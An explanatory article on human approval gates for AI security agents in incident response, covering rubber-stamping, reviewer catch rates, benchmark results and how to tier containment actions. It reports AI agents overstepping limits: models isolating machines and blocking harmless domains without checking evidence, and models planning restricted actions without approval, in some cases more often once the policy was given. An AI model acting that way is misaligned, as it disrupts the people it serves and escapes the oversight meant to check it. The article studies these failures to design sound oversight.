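# Human approval of security actions taken by AI: workload, rubber-stamping and simulated reviewers

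## What an approval gate does in incident response

An approval gate is a point at which software stops and waits for a person to approve or reject an action it proposes. Security teams place these gates in front of AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that can look things up, operate other software and carry out tasks with many steps. An agent may be able to cut a computer off from the network, disable an employee's account or block an internet domain. These are containment actions, which limit an attack but can also stop people from working if the agent has misread the situation. An action's blast radius is how much of the organisation's work it disrupts if it is wrong. Isolating one laptop by mistake might interrupt one person's work for an afternoon, while isolating the payroll server could disrupt far more of the organisation's work.

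Incident responders sought approval for some actions before AI was involved. Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) note in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, guidance from the US standards institute NIST, that an organisation's leadership may hold the decision on high-impact steps such as shutting down a critical service. AI agents can now make these requests, and make them more often, because an agent can assemble a case for action in about a second and keep doing so all day. Somebody then has to judge each case.

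### From alert to recovery

An organisation's security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches its systems for attacks and responds to them. The team works from alerts, which are messages from monitoring tools that something looks odd, such as a login from an unusual country. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual division of labour. First-tier analysts sort incoming alerts, second-tier analysts investigate the ones that look serious, and a third tier hunts for hidden attackers and does forensic work. Most alerts come to nothing. In one large SOC that the survey cites, only about 0.01% of daily alerts, or one in ten thousand, were linked to a real attack. Teams accept this because more sensitive detection rules miss fewer attacks, but no team has enough analysts to look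 at every alert, and the result is alert fatigue.

The response team starts with triage, deciding whether the attack is real, how bad it is and how urgent. It then investigates what happened, in what order, and which machines and accounts the attacker reached. The next step is containment, which Nelson and colleagues define as preventing the incident from expanding. After that the team removes whatever the attacker left behind and restores service, for instance by rebuilding machines from clean backups and changing passwords. In practice the order is looser. A team may contain an attack before understanding it, or may delay containment to gather evidence, which the NIST guidance treats as legitimate but dangerous.

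SOCs automated parts of incident response well before language models arrived. The usual tool runs playbooks, fixed sequences of steps that start when a particular kind of event occurs. A playbook for malware might isolate the laptop, open a ticket and notify the owner. Mistaken containment was already a risk. Australian government guidance, *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), warns that a badly configured platform may mistake ordinary behaviour for an incident, isolate it and disrupt services. But somebody wrote the playbook's conditions in advance, and anyone on the team can read them.

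An agent decides what to look up next based on what it has just found, and it fits the response to its own explanation of the events. At triage, Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent examines the evidence behind each alert it supports, closes the ones it classifies as false alarms, leaves the real attacks open for an analyst, and explains every verdict in writing. For investigation, Microsoft describes an agent that responds to a stolen password by searching for related activity across accounts, computers and email. For recovery, *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a fully autonomous platform that starts the restoration itself and writes the incident report.

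Security agents differ in whether they can contain an attack without human approval. The security firm Blackpoint sells an agent that autonomously contains high-confidence attacks on user accounts, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026). *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a survey of security agents, describes a design in which the agent gathers evidence, ranks explanations and drafts a recommendation, and an analyst validates the finding before any sensitive action.

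An approval gate creates more work for an agent than for a playbook. A team can review a playbook once and rely on that review until the network changes. An agent's reasoning is new each time, so somebody has to check each proposal.

### One incident, from login to log entry

*AgentSOC* (Roy and Singh, 2026), a design for an agent of this kind, gives an example of the events that can lead to an approval request. An attacker phishes the password of an employee in the finance department and logs in to a company workstation. Over the next few minutes, different tools raise separate alerts about suspicious use of a Windows scripting tool, an irregular request for a login ticket, signs that someone is harvesting stored passwords, and a move toward a database server that the employee has never used.

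The agent first merges the alerts into one record and adds what the company knows about the people and machines involved. The account belongs to finance, and the server holds the finance database, which the company rates 9 out of 10 for importance. A language model then proposes explanations and attaches a confidence score to each:

- misuse of stolen credentials, 0.74
- abuse of login tickets to gain higher privileges, 0.52
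- an innocent misconfiguration, 0.21

The scores add up to 1.47, so they cannot be the probabilities of three rival explanations, and an analyst who reads 0.74 as a 74% chance of an attack has misread it. Next, a conventional program compares each explanation with a map of the network and discards the innocent one because it finds no service or task associated with that user.

Finally, the agent ranks the possible actions. Each gets a number between 0 and 1 for how well it would contain the attack and another for how much it would disrupt the business, and its score is 0.7 × containment − 0.3 × disruption. Isolating the workstation scores 0.7 × 0.92 − 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.599. Disabling the account scores 0.7 × 0.84 − 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.498. Only watching scores 0.105. The whole sequence took about half a second, nearly all of it spent in the language model. Roy and Singh ran it as a small prototype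 on an artificial network of 50 nodes, using simplified disruption scores and without carrying out any actions. The case therefore illustrates the mechanism but is not evidence that the ranking would be right in a real company.

The design sends plans with a high projected impact to an analyst and lets lower-risk ones proceed. Suppose this company allows the agent to isolate a workstation but requires a person's approval to disable an account. After the agent isolates the workstation, the attacker still has the password and could log in from another machine, so the agent proposes to disable the account too and has to wait for approval.

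The request joins a list of pending actions. Microsoft documents this step for its email security product, where pending actions include deleting messages and turning off external mail forwarding. The analyst opens the entry, reads the details in a side panel, and presses Approve to start the action or Reject to prevent it. The list also has a history tab beside the pending one, according to Microsoft's *The Action center*.

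The analyst may know things that the agent does not. Perhaps the employee moved to a new project yesterday and needs that database, in which case the explanation the agent rejected was correct. A phone call would settle the question but take a few minutes. If the analyst approves, the company's identity system disables the account, and the employee loses access to email and files until someone restores the account.

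An approval gate also produces a log entry. In *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), another agent design, an analyst must click a button before the agent can disconnect a machine. A tamper-resistant log, filed under the incident's number, runs from the agent's first reasoning steps to the human sign-off. It includes the evidence cited, the agent's confidence, the policy version in force and the exact time. Risk officers who reviewed it before deployment repeatedly identified the log as the system's most critical asset. Such a log can show only that the analyst clicked, not whether they read the evidence first.

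### Approval, supervision and review

When approval is required before an action, the agent does not act until a person agrees. Of the forms of human control surveyed in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), only this one pauses the agent for a human decision. Under supervision, the agent acts immediately while a person watches and can interrupt or override it. Under retrospective review, the agent also acts immediately, and someone examines the records later.

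Mohsin and colleagues give examples of each level of human oversight. A system that detects malware may start its isolation routine but wait for an analyst's confirmation before it acts on a critical server. An agent may remove phishing emails and block hostile addresses by itself, while analysts check in periodically or when it flags a case as uncertain. At the highest level of autonomy, analysts only audit the agent's decisions and set its policy.

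Names for these arrangements vary enough to mislead. *The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Zeltser, 2026) uses "gate" for any point where a person approves, overrides or rolls back an action, which includes supervision and some review. In the narrower sense used here, a gate always comes before the action. Mohsin and colleagues use "human-in-the-loop" in the name of a level at which, by their description, the agent acts and analysts only supervise. A more reliable guide than the label is whether the action would have gone ahead if nobody had been looking.

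Approval gates and supervision also differ in what happens when an analyst does not respond. At a gate, the action is not taken, so a mistaken proposal does no harm but a real attack continues. Under supervision, the action stands, so a real attack is contained but a mistake stays in place until someone notices. Neither default suits every action, so many organisations sort actions into tiers of authority and require approval only for some.

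### How a gate fails

A gate can fail by letting through a wrong proposal, which is an action the agent asks to take but should not, such as isolating a healthy server. It can also fail by rejecting a correct proposal, which lets the attack continue, or by reaching the correct decision too late to matter.

A late approval is easy to overlook because it looks like any other approval in the log. Microsoft (2026) compares a phishing campaign that took roughly fourteen days with similar activity a year later that took 85 minutes and grew from 10 targeted users to 3,000. These are two cases from one vendor, and attacks vary widely, but if a containment request had waited an hour for approval, most of the second attack would already have been over. For this reason, some containment doesn't wait for approval. Since 2023, Microsoft's Defender software has automatically isolated computers, disabled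 compromised accounts and blocked hostile addresses within policy limits.

The catch rate, *c*, is the share of wrong proposals that the reviewer rejects, and the false rejection rate, *f*, is the share of correct proposals they reject. A good reviewer has a high *c* and a low *f*, and decides in time.

Rubber-stamping means approving a proposal without checking it well enough to notice if it is wrong. It often does no visible damage, because the proposal may well be correct. One possible cause is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output and discount evidence against it. Another is approval fatigue, the decline in a reviewer's scrutiny as approval requests accumulate. Approval fatigue resembles the alert fatigue already familiar in SOCs, but it is more dangerous because it occurs later in the process, when a careless click triggers an action.

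A reviewer's catch rate, the share of wrong proposals they reject, is hard to observe in ordinary work because nobody labels the wrong proposals in advance and some are never discovered. A team can measure it with a seeded test, in which it adds deliberately wrong proposals to the review queue, blocks them from taking effect, and counts how many the reviewer rejects. Researchers who evaluate agents often replace the human reviewer with a simulated approver, which can be a rule, a probability or a language model.

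### Sixty proposals in a day

Suppose an agent proposes 60 containment actions in a 12-hour day, one every twelve minutes on average, and six of them (10%) are wrong. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from a real SOC. The agent can be right nine times out of ten even when only one alert in ten thousand is real, because its proposals come from the alerts left after triage, which discards nearly all the false ones.

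| | Reviewer approves | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 54 correct proposals | 54 × (1 − *f*) attacks contained, if the approval is in time | 54 × *f* attacks left running |
| 6 wrong proposals | 6 × (1 − *c*) needless disruptions | 6 × *c* mistakes stopped |

A reviewer who catches 50% of wrong actions and rejects 5% of correct ones lets through an average of three wrong actions a day and blocks 2.7 correct ones.

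Neither rate means much without the other, because careful checking shows up as a gap between them. A reviewer who rejects everything has a perfect catch rate but contains no attacks. One who rejects a random 10% of requests without reading any has *c* and *f* both at 10%, and on an average day stops 0.6 mistakes and blocks 5.4 correct actions.

Counting how often the reviewer was right doesn't help much either. If six of 60 requests are wrong, someone who approves them all unread is right 54 times, or 90% of the time, but catches none of the wrong ones. A flawless reviewer approves 54 and rejects six. Because the number of wrong requests varies from day to day, a manager who saw only the approval counts from a single shift would struggle to tell the two reviewers apart.

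## What the agent gets wrong, and which errors reach the reviewer

An agent makes an error of action when it proposes something wrong, and an error of omission when it fails to propose something it should. A reviewer can stop an error of action by rejecting the request, but an error of omission produces no request to reject.

*SecODD* (2026), which adapts the idea of permitted operating conditions from self-driving cars to cyber-defence agents, describes a hypothetical error of action. An agent detects a program renaming files in bulk on an important application server, as part of a data migration the company has approved. Ransomware, which locks an organisation's files so that attackers can demand payment, can behave the same way, so the agent cuts the server off from the network, disrupting a service that customers use. The agent read the logs correctly but had no information about the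 migration. An analyst who knew about it could have stopped the isolation at an approval gate.

### Real threats and innocent targets

OpenSec (2026), a simulator for incident-response agents, gave language models working containment tools and counted how often the models used them on the wrong target. Each episode is one attack that begins with a phishing email. The attacker then uses the stolen password, moves to another machine, reaches the data and tries to send it out. A second language model plays the attacker. Fixed rules hold it to that sequence, and it keeps advancing while the defending agent works.

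The agent has 15 steps. At each one it can search the logs, open an alert or an email, isolate a computer, block a domain, reset a user's account, or finish by submitting a report. A fixed program then compares the agent's actions with the correct ones. The agent gets no credit for containment if it writes in its report that a computer needs isolating but never isolates it.

Each model played 40 episodes. In the first results, from January 2026, four models took containment action in 62.5–100% of episodes and at least one wrong containment action in 45–82.5%. All four found the real threat when they acted, but they also acted against harmless targets. According to *frontier security agents lack restraint* (2026), the developer's account of the results, GPT-5.2 repeatedly blocked harmless billing and HR domains. It also kept isolating the computer that the scenario uses for the attacker's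 next move. A human responder might defend isolating that computer as a precaution, but the scoring counts it as an error.

The models often acted before checking. They fetched trusted evidence about the target before only 37.5–54.2% of their containment actions. Isolating a computer without first looking up any logs that mention it counts as a failure, even if it was the right computer to isolate.

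Newer models have replaced all four. The developer added four more by February 2026, and the two newest from Anthropic had the highest rates of wrong containment.

| Model | Episodes with any containment | Episodes with wrong containment | Actions with trusted evidence first | Wrong actions per correct one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 100% | 82.5% | 37.5% | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 54.2% | 0.42 |
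| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 75% | 57.5% | 42.9% | 0.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 62.5% | 45% | 39.2% | 0.44 |
| *Added by February 2026* | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 100% | 97.5% | 62.6% | 0.79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 100% | 92.5% | 72.2% | 0.39 |
| GPT-5.2 Codex (OpenAI) | 97.5% | 60% | 35.2% | 0.21 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | 52.5% | 45% | 26.7% | 0.69 |

Sonnet 4.6 checked its evidence far more often than Sonnet 4.5, but it took a wrong action in twice as many episodes. Checking first is evidently not enough to prevent wrong actions if the agent then acts on too many targets.

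These eight models are now out of date too, so the results are a better guide to the kinds of error to expect than to how often a current agent makes them. With 40 episodes per model, chance could move some of the episode percentages by about 15 points either way. The developer also had no human baseline, so it is unclear how many wrong actions a hurried analyst would have taken. Every episode contains text that an attacker has written into logs and emails to mislead the agent, so the results describe agents under deliberate deception.

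Sonnet 4.5 took its first containment action at step 10.6 on average, compared with step 4.1 for GPT-5.2, and had one of the two lowest rates of wrong containment. But in 15 of its 40 episodes it investigated, submitted a report and contained nothing, and the attacker reached the data-theft stage in all 15. A reviewer at an approval gate would have received no requests in those episodes. OpenSec deducts points for wrong containment but not for missed containment, and an agent that never acted would have a wrong-containment rate of zero.

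### Wrong verdicts on alerts

Before an agent can propose containment, it usually has to decide whether an alert is real. In *SIR-Bench*, Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026) tested an agent built at Amazon Web Services on this decision. They took 129 patterns from past incidents, used a language model to write variations, and replayed them in cloud test environments. This produced 794 cases, of which 475 were attacks and 319 were false alarms.

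The agent recognised 97.1% of the attacks, missing 14, and rejected 73.4% of the false alarms, mistaking 85 for attacks. It did worst on false alarms about malicious files, rejecting only 47.8% of them, probably because the available logs contain little about what happens inside a machine. Begimher and colleagues estimate that second-tier analysts recognise roughly 85–90% of attacks and reject roughly 70–80% of false alarms. Those figures come from operational records, so the analysts were not working on the same cases as the agent.

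*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) reported much worse results six months later. The researchers gave agents 1,247 alerts from a recorded network, 225 of them caused by an attack, and let the agents search the surrounding logs. They tested five common ways of organising an agent's reasoning, all with GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. The agents wrongly closed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts.

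The investigation records help explain why. An agent often searched for related activity, found nothing, and took this as a sign that the alert was harmless, though it may only have searched for the wrong thing. One of the five designs dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches found no records, compared with 30.3% when at least one search found something.

Asking the agent to review its own verdict lowered its accuracy. One self-reviewing design corrected 16 wrong verdicts but changed 79 correct ones to wrong, and another corrected 25 but changed 132 to wrong. The agents also investigated no more thoroughly before closing an alert than before passing it on, although nobody may look at an alert again once it is closed.

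Tsegai and colleagues then redesigned the agent to address these failures. One instance of the model gathers evidence and commits to a verdict. A second challenges the verdict without seeing the reasoning behind it. A third makes the final decision and requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. With the same GPT-4.1, the new design missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, close to the 18.0% that came from the attack. The older designs therefore missed so many attacks largely because of how they organised the investigation, and a buyer who knows only which model an agent uses cannot tell how many attacks it will miss.

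### Episodes, alerts and actions

OpenSec's main error rate is a poor basis for ranking these agents because it counts episodes, each of which can contain several actions. If an agent isolates the right computer, resets the right account and blocks one harmless domain, the whole episode counts as wrong, though two of the three actions were correct.

GPT-5.2 took at least one wrong action in 82.5% of episodes, but only 0.45 wrong actions for each correct one, so roughly 31% of its containment actions were wrong. The same calculation gives about 44% for Opus 4.6 and 17% for GPT-5.2 Codex. (The developer calls the ratio of wrong to correct actions the "blast radius", which here doesn't mean the amount of work an action disrupts.) A reviewer at a gate judges individual actions rather than whole episodes, so these lower percentages are closer to the error rate they would face, though still above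 the 10% in the illustrative day of 60 proposals.

Tsegai and colleagues counted alerts rather than attacks, and one attack can set off hundreds of alerts. All 225 attack alerts came from a single four-day campaign, and 220 of them came from two noisy kinds of scanning at its start. Missing 40% of these alerts does not mean missing 40% of attacks, because one escalated alert may lead an analyst to the rest. But the redesigned agent missed four of the five alerts from other stages, including one of the two raised when the attacker gained higher privileges. One alert of that kind can matter more than a hundred about scanning, though five alerts are too few to generalise from.

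Each case in SIR-Bench ends in a verdict, with no containment action. The agent mistook 26.6% of false alarms for attacks, but a reviewer needs to know the share of proposals that are wrong, which depends on how many incoming alerts are real. In the benchmark, where 60% of cases were attacks, 85 of the agent's 546 "attack" verdicts were wrong, or 16%. If only ten alerts in a thousand were real, and detection and rejection rates stayed the same, the agent would recognise nearly all ten attacks but also mistake about 263 harmless alerts for attacks, so 96% of its "attack" verdicts would be wrong. If it proposed containment after each of these verdicts, the reviewer would have to reject nearly all of its requests.

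### Attacks that produce no request

Even a careful reviewer can judge only what the agent proposes. If the agent closes a real attack as harmless, it does not ask for approval to contain the attack.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) measured how many attacks are missed this way. Canale simulated a 200-person company modelled on Google's published descriptions of its infrastructure. One two-day run contained 73 attacks, and the detection software raised alerts for 39 of them. A language model then read each alert and could close it as harmless.

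The model closed about 90% of the false alarms, reducing them from 32.7 a day to around three. It also closed every alert for some of the attacks, which removed those attacks from the analysts' queue. Gemini 4, a current model, removed 12 of the 39 detected attacks (31%) when set to a low level of reasoning, and a smaller Google model removed 17 (44%).

With Gemini 4, 27 of the original 73 attacks were still visible to analysts. If an agent had used these verdicts to decide what to contain, even a reviewer who judged every proposal correctly could have done nothing about the other 46. Attacks could also go missing unnoticed in the illustrative day of 60 proposals. If the 54 correct proposals each concern a separate attack, and are what remains after a model has erased 31–44% of the attacks it saw, another 24 to 42 attacks produced no request. The reviewer's catch rate and false rejection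 rate would be the same as if no attacks had been erased.

Canale also simulated letting the model's verdicts trigger containment, and two of the 16 daily actions hit harmless activity. With an approval gate, a reviewer would have seen both mistakes but none of the erased attacks.

In interviews for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), 25 SOC practitioners said their concern was shifting from false alarms to attacks missed because people rely too heavily on language models. An obvious remedy is to have analysts review the closed alerts, but they may fail to correct a mistaken "harmless" verdict even when they see it.

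### Limiting what the model may close

Canale addressed this with a fixed policy that determines, before the model reads any alerts, which ones it may close. Rare and severe warnings go straight to analysts, as does any other alert with a risk score of 0.9 or more. The model reads the rest and may close an alert only if it judges it harmless with a stated confidence of at least 0.9. Analysts receive the others.

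Over three simulated two-day periods, the detection software found 127 of 209 attacks. Of these, 102 reached analysts regardless of what the model decided, and the other 25 reached them only if the model did not dismiss them. Gemini 4 dismissed none of the 25 while cutting false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. In three new simulations, however, it dismissed four of the 23 attacks that depended on its decision.

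The policy explains only part of the improvement. Canale had also upgraded the detection software that feeds the model, and this had the largest effect. In one simulation, 37% of all attacks stayed visible to analysts with the old software and 67% with the new, with Gemini 4 as the model and the same number of false alarms in both cases. The new software links evidence across accounts and machines, so one attack tends to raise several alerts. In the first three simulations, Gemini 4 still closed 109 alerts that contained evidence of an attack, but each of those attacks had another alert open. The restrictions on what the model could close kept about four more attacks visible to analysts.

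The confidence threshold also offers less protection than it appears to. Canale trained a small model to do the same job, and its confidence was 0.9 on every answer, so the threshold never stopped it from closing anything. One version closed 15 of the 25 attacks left to it.

A policy for closing alerts doesn't help when an attack raises no alert. Canale had tuned the detection rules on some types of attack and held out others. The software found 113 of 128 attacks of the types used for tuning, but only 14 of 81 attacks of the held-out types. These simulations contain far more attacks than a real company of 200 people would see, but the gap suggests that a team that judges its detection by past incidents could overestimate how well it will detect new types of attack.

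An agent could in principle search for such attacks itself. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) gave five models databases of 75,000 to 135,000 raw log records with no alerts or hints. The best of them, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly flagged only 3.8% of the malicious events on average. Newer models may do much better, and finding a few events can be enough to expose an attack.

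### Correct proposals that leave something out

An agent can also find the attack, propose the right action and stop too soon. In *SecRespond*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 23 models, most of them newer than those in OpenSec, investigate copies of ten hacked cloud computers and write cleanup plans. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, scoring 79.0% for finding problems and 65.7% for planning how to fix them. Both scores are averages over nine computers, because it refused to work on the tenth. The models only wrote plans, so the scores do not include any damage from carrying them out. Opus 4.7 was also one of three tested models that did the grading, so it helped grade its own work.

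All 23 models were better at finding problems than at fixing them, and Wang and colleagues attribute the gap largely to incomplete fixes, not wrong ones. A model typically recommended stopping a malicious program and deleting its file, but left out changing the stolen passwords or blocking the attacker's connection. A reviewer who sees only the first two steps should approve them, since both are correct. But the attacker still has a working password, and the reviewer will notice only if they already know what a complete response would include.

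## Choosing which actions wait for a person

A team has to decide which of the agent's actions need a person's approval first. Requiring approval for every action would fill the reviewer's day with routine requests such as log searches, but if no action needed approval, all of the agent's wrong containment actions would take effect. The choice depends on how much harm a mistake could do as well as on how accurate the agent is. An agent that is wrong one time in ten may be safe to let act on laptops without approval, but far too dangerous to let act on the payroll server that way.

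### Rating each action

The team starts by listing everything the agent can do. The permissions on the agent's accounts are a better source than the product brochure, because an agent with permission to reset one password may be able to reset all of them. The team then rates each action on four points: how easily someone can undo it, how many systems or users it could affect, how often the agent proposes it wrongly, and how much an attacker gains while it waits for approval. The ratings place the action in one of four tiers: run without review, run and have a person review it afterwards, wait for a person's approval, or never run.

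In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) proposes a similar procedure and treats reversibility as the most important rating. Ghanem also asks whether anything independent of the model, such as a fixed test, can check the action, and whether an attacker could shape the evidence behind it. For example, if an agent disables any account after ten failed logins, an attacker can easily lock out the security team. Ghanem argues from earlier research and ran no experiment.

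One company's list might look like this, with illustrative ratings:

| Action | Undoing it | Harm if wrong | Harm of waiting | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search logs and add context to an alert | Nothing to undo | Almost none | Slows every investigation | Run alone |
| Block an outside address for an hour | Expires by itself | A website stops working for a while | High | Run, review afterwards |
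| Isolate an employee's laptop | Minutes | One person stops working | High | Run, review afterwards |
| Isolate the payment server | Minutes, but lost sales stay lost | Customers can't pay | High | Wait for approval |
| Erase and rebuild a computer | Impossible without a backup | Lost files and evidence | Low once the computer is isolated | Wait for approval |
| Reset every password in the company | Days | Everybody loses access | Varies | Never run |

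The payment server is the hard case, because a mistake and a delay can both do serious harm. Ghanem recommends not giving the agent any action that is too risky to run without approval and too urgent to wait for it. An analyst can still take the action by hand.

The reversibility rating is easy to get wrong. Reconnecting a server should take a minute, but it may take half a day if other systems fail to find it again. *SecODD*, the framework that borrows from self-driving cars, requires the team to rehearse each reversal. If the rehearsal fails or takes too long, the agent loses the authority to take that action until the team has tested it again.

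A team should measure the agent's error rate on its own network and separately for each kind of action, since an agent may be good at spotting stolen passwords and bad at judging servers. It can do this by letting the agent make proposals that nobody carries out while analysts decide the same cases independently. This takes longer than it sounds, because even if the agent makes 30 proposals to isolate a server and none is wrong, its true error rate could still be nearly 10%.

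A single tier per action may also be too coarse. *SecODD* grants permission for combinations of asset, time, data sensitivity and response. In its worked example, the agent may isolate test machines by itself, but needs two people to approve isolating a service that customers use. It may only propose actions during maintenance and migrations, or whenever its information about planned changes is missing or out of date. This rule would have stopped the agent that mistook a data migration for ransomware. Strong signs of ransomware can also temporarily permit an isolation that the normal rules forbid.

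### When a gate pays

Ratings like "high" and "low" leave plenty of room for argument, and a rough calculation can settle some of it. It uses the catch rate *c* and the false rejection rate *f*, along with five other quantities:

- *p*, the chance that a proposal is wrong
- *W*, the harm of carrying out a wrong action
- *D*, the harm of delaying a right one
- *M*, the harm of refusing a right one
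- *r*, the cost of one review

Without a gate, wrong actions cost an average of *p·W* per proposal. A reviewer who catches a share *c* of them saves *p·c·W*. But a share 1 − *p* of proposals are right, and the gate harms those. The reviewer approves most of them late, at a cost of *D* each, and refuses a share *f*, at a cost of *M* each. Every proposal also takes up some of the reviewer's time. The gate is therefore better than letting the agent act alone if

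*p·c·W* > (1 − *p*)·[(1 − *f*)·*D* + *f·M*] + *r*

Suppose that 10% of proposals are wrong, and that the reviewer catches 46% of the wrong ones and refuses 5% of the right ones. Delaying a right action costs $500, refusing one costs $5,000, and a review costs $15. These values are illustrative. The right-hand side is 0.9 × (0.95 × 500 + 0.05 × 5,000) + 15, or about $668 per proposal.

The gate breaks even when a mistake costs about $14,500. If wrongly isolating a laptop costs $200, the gate saves 0.10 × 0.46 × $200, or about $9, and costs more than seventy times that. The gate is well worth having for a payment server if wrongly isolating it costs $100,000, because the saving is then $4,600.

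Of the $668, delay accounts for about $428 and mistaken refusals for $225, while the reviewer's time is the smallest part. A company that wants to reduce this cost should therefore try to get faster answers before looking for cheaper reviewers, especially if requests have to queue.

The result for the payment server depends on the reviewer checking each request. If the reviewer catches only 5% of wrong proposals, the gate saves $500, which is less than it costs. This reviewer also refuses 5% of right proposals, so the refusals are unrelated to whether the agent is right. The company would do better to remove the gate or find out why nobody is reading the requests.

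The inequality compares a gate only with letting the agent act alone. The company could also forbid the action, which avoids every wrong isolation but costs *M* each time the agent would have been right. The table gives the average total cost per proposal for each choice.

| | Agent acts alone | Gate, *c* = 46% | Gate, *c* = 5% | Action forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | $20 | $678 | $687 | $4,500 |
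| Payment server | $10,000 | $6,068 | $10,168 | $4,500 |

For the payment server, the gate with the better reviewer costs less than letting the agent act alone, but forbidding the action costs less than either. The gate becomes the cheapest choice only if the reviewer catches more than about 62% of wrong proposals. This assumes that an attack does the full $5,000 of damage whenever the agent can't act. If analysts would contain some of those attacks by hand, forbidding the action would cost even less.

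The calculation uses averages, but security losses are very uneven. A delay usually does little harm, but occasionally it lets an attacker reach everything. Mistakes can also happen together. If a faulty update makes the agent misjudge one server, it may misjudge fifty similar servers in the same minute, and the combined outage may do far more harm than fifty separate ones. Ghanem suggests limiting how many actions an agent can take in a given period, which helps contain simultaneous mistakes in a way that a lower average error rate doesn't.

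### How existing designs sort actions

*SENTINEL-RL* sorts actions into three tiers, mainly by whether they are reversible. The agent searches logs and gathers evidence by itself. It also carries out reversible containment, such as quarantining an inbox, once a second language model has checked the reasoning. An analyst must click to approve disconnecting a machine or shutting down part of the network. This conflicts with other passages in the paper, which require a person's approval for every change to the company's systems.

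Roy and Singh route plans by business impact instead. Their AgentSOC sends a plan to an analyst if it would cause too much disruption, though they don't give the cutoff. Isolating the finance employee's workstation, a common containment action, has a disruption rating of only 0.15 out of 1, so AgentSOC might well do it without approval. The same isolation would have to wait for a person under the three tiers of *SENTINEL-RL*, which count disconnecting a machine as irreversible.

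AgentSOC's ranking formula also leaves out *p*, so it gives an action the same score whether the agent is nearly certain of the attack or only suspects one. A team that uses the ranking to decide which actions need approval would have to add the chance of error to it.

Neither design has much evidence to support how it sorts actions. Roy and Singh worked through one incident without carrying out any actions. *SENTINEL-RL* has a more substantial evaluation, but it covers detection. In a set of real login records containing a staged attack, 91% of the events the system flagged were malicious, and it found 87% of the malicious events. The trained part of the system chooses between four kinds of lookup and a final verdict, so the test involved no containment decisions. *SENTINEL-RL* also reports a median of 6.3 seconds for a full cycle ending in human approval, but the measurement stops when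 the recommendation appears on the analyst's screen, so it doesn't include the analyst's decision.

Microsoft's commercial Defender software lets customers choose which actions need approval based on the asset affected. *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* explains that an administrator can set each group of devices to full automation, approval for some or all repairs, or no automated response. Administrators can also exempt particular accounts and network addresses from automatic containment. Microsoft advises against exemptions because they weaken protection. That is probably true, but the customer suffers the outage if Defender isolates the wrong server.

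#### Rules outside the model

Once a team has chosen its tiers, the easiest way to make the agent follow them is to write the rules into the model's instructions. *SOCpilot* (Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 200 real incidents from a financial company's SOC.

Two models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, drafted a response to each incident from a menu of five actions. The policy required approval for two of them, isolating a computer and restoring one to service. Each model drafted every response twice, once with the policy in its instructions and once without, for 800 plans in all. A plan broke the policy if it included either restricted action without a record of approval.

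Adding the policy reduced GPT-5.2's violations slightly, from 54% of plans to 47%, but raised Sonnet 4.6's from 36% to 87%. Barbieri and colleagues don't establish why, and newer models may behave differently. But a team that tested its instructions on one model and then used the same instructions with the other could have ended up with many more violations.

Their alternative is a fixed program that reads each finished plan and removes any restricted action that lacks approval. It removed 466 actions across the 800 plans, of which 431 were restorations and 35 were isolations. Because it follows explicit rules, it treats identical plans identically, whichever model wrote them.

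The 466 unapproved actions weren't necessarily wrong. Restoring a computer is often appropriate at the end of an incident, and the data didn't include the company's internal approval records. A working gate would more likely send such actions to an analyst than delete them. Barbieri and colleagues also analysed that option, which would have produced 466 requests, or more than one for every two plans. Almost all would have concerned recovery, so a team that planned its gate around containment could badly underestimate the review work.

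The study also found that deleting the actions never removed a step that the company's analysts had taken in the same incident. This is weaker evidence than it appears. The analysts' records contained no restorations, so deleting one could never count as a loss. For isolations, the study inferred approval from the analysts' recorded tasks, so the program was unlikely to delete an isolation that an analyst had performed. The experiment does show that a simple program can enforce a rule that the models didn't reliably follow. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so whether the rule was a good one remains unknown.

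*Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem* (2026) also puts the decision in a rule engine, which can forbid action against a list of protected addresses and require approval for medium-risk events. The subsystem records the approval separately from the result. If an analyst approves a block that then fails because of a firewall error, a log with only one field could make this look like a refusal or a successful containment.

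#### Permission that expires

A tier may no longer be right six months after the team chooses it, for example because the vendor has updated the model or a test server has started handling real payments. Zeltser's Security Autonomy Matrix addresses this with a table that has one row for each security workflow. Each row records how independently the agent may take each kind of action, who is accountable, where a person can intervene, what harm remains possible, and which events should reopen the decision. The row also has an expiry date, after which someone has to decide again.

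Zeltser's example is an agent that removes phishing emails from employees' inboxes. It can safely read every message, but a wrong deletion may permanently destroy a legitimate email. Listing reading and deleting as separate actions makes this risk obvious and suggests a simple fix, which is to have the agent move messages to a quarantine folder instead. Most mistakes would then be easy to reverse, and the action might not need a person's approval.

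Zeltser proposes the matrix but offers no test of whether teams that use it make better decisions. It does address a real gap, since 39% of organisations in a 2026 survey by the training organisation SANS, which Zeltser cites, described their use of generative AI for security as informal, with no policy. The software also has to enforce each row's expiry date. Otherwise the agent keeps its permissions after the row expires and works without authorisation, possibly without anyone noticing.

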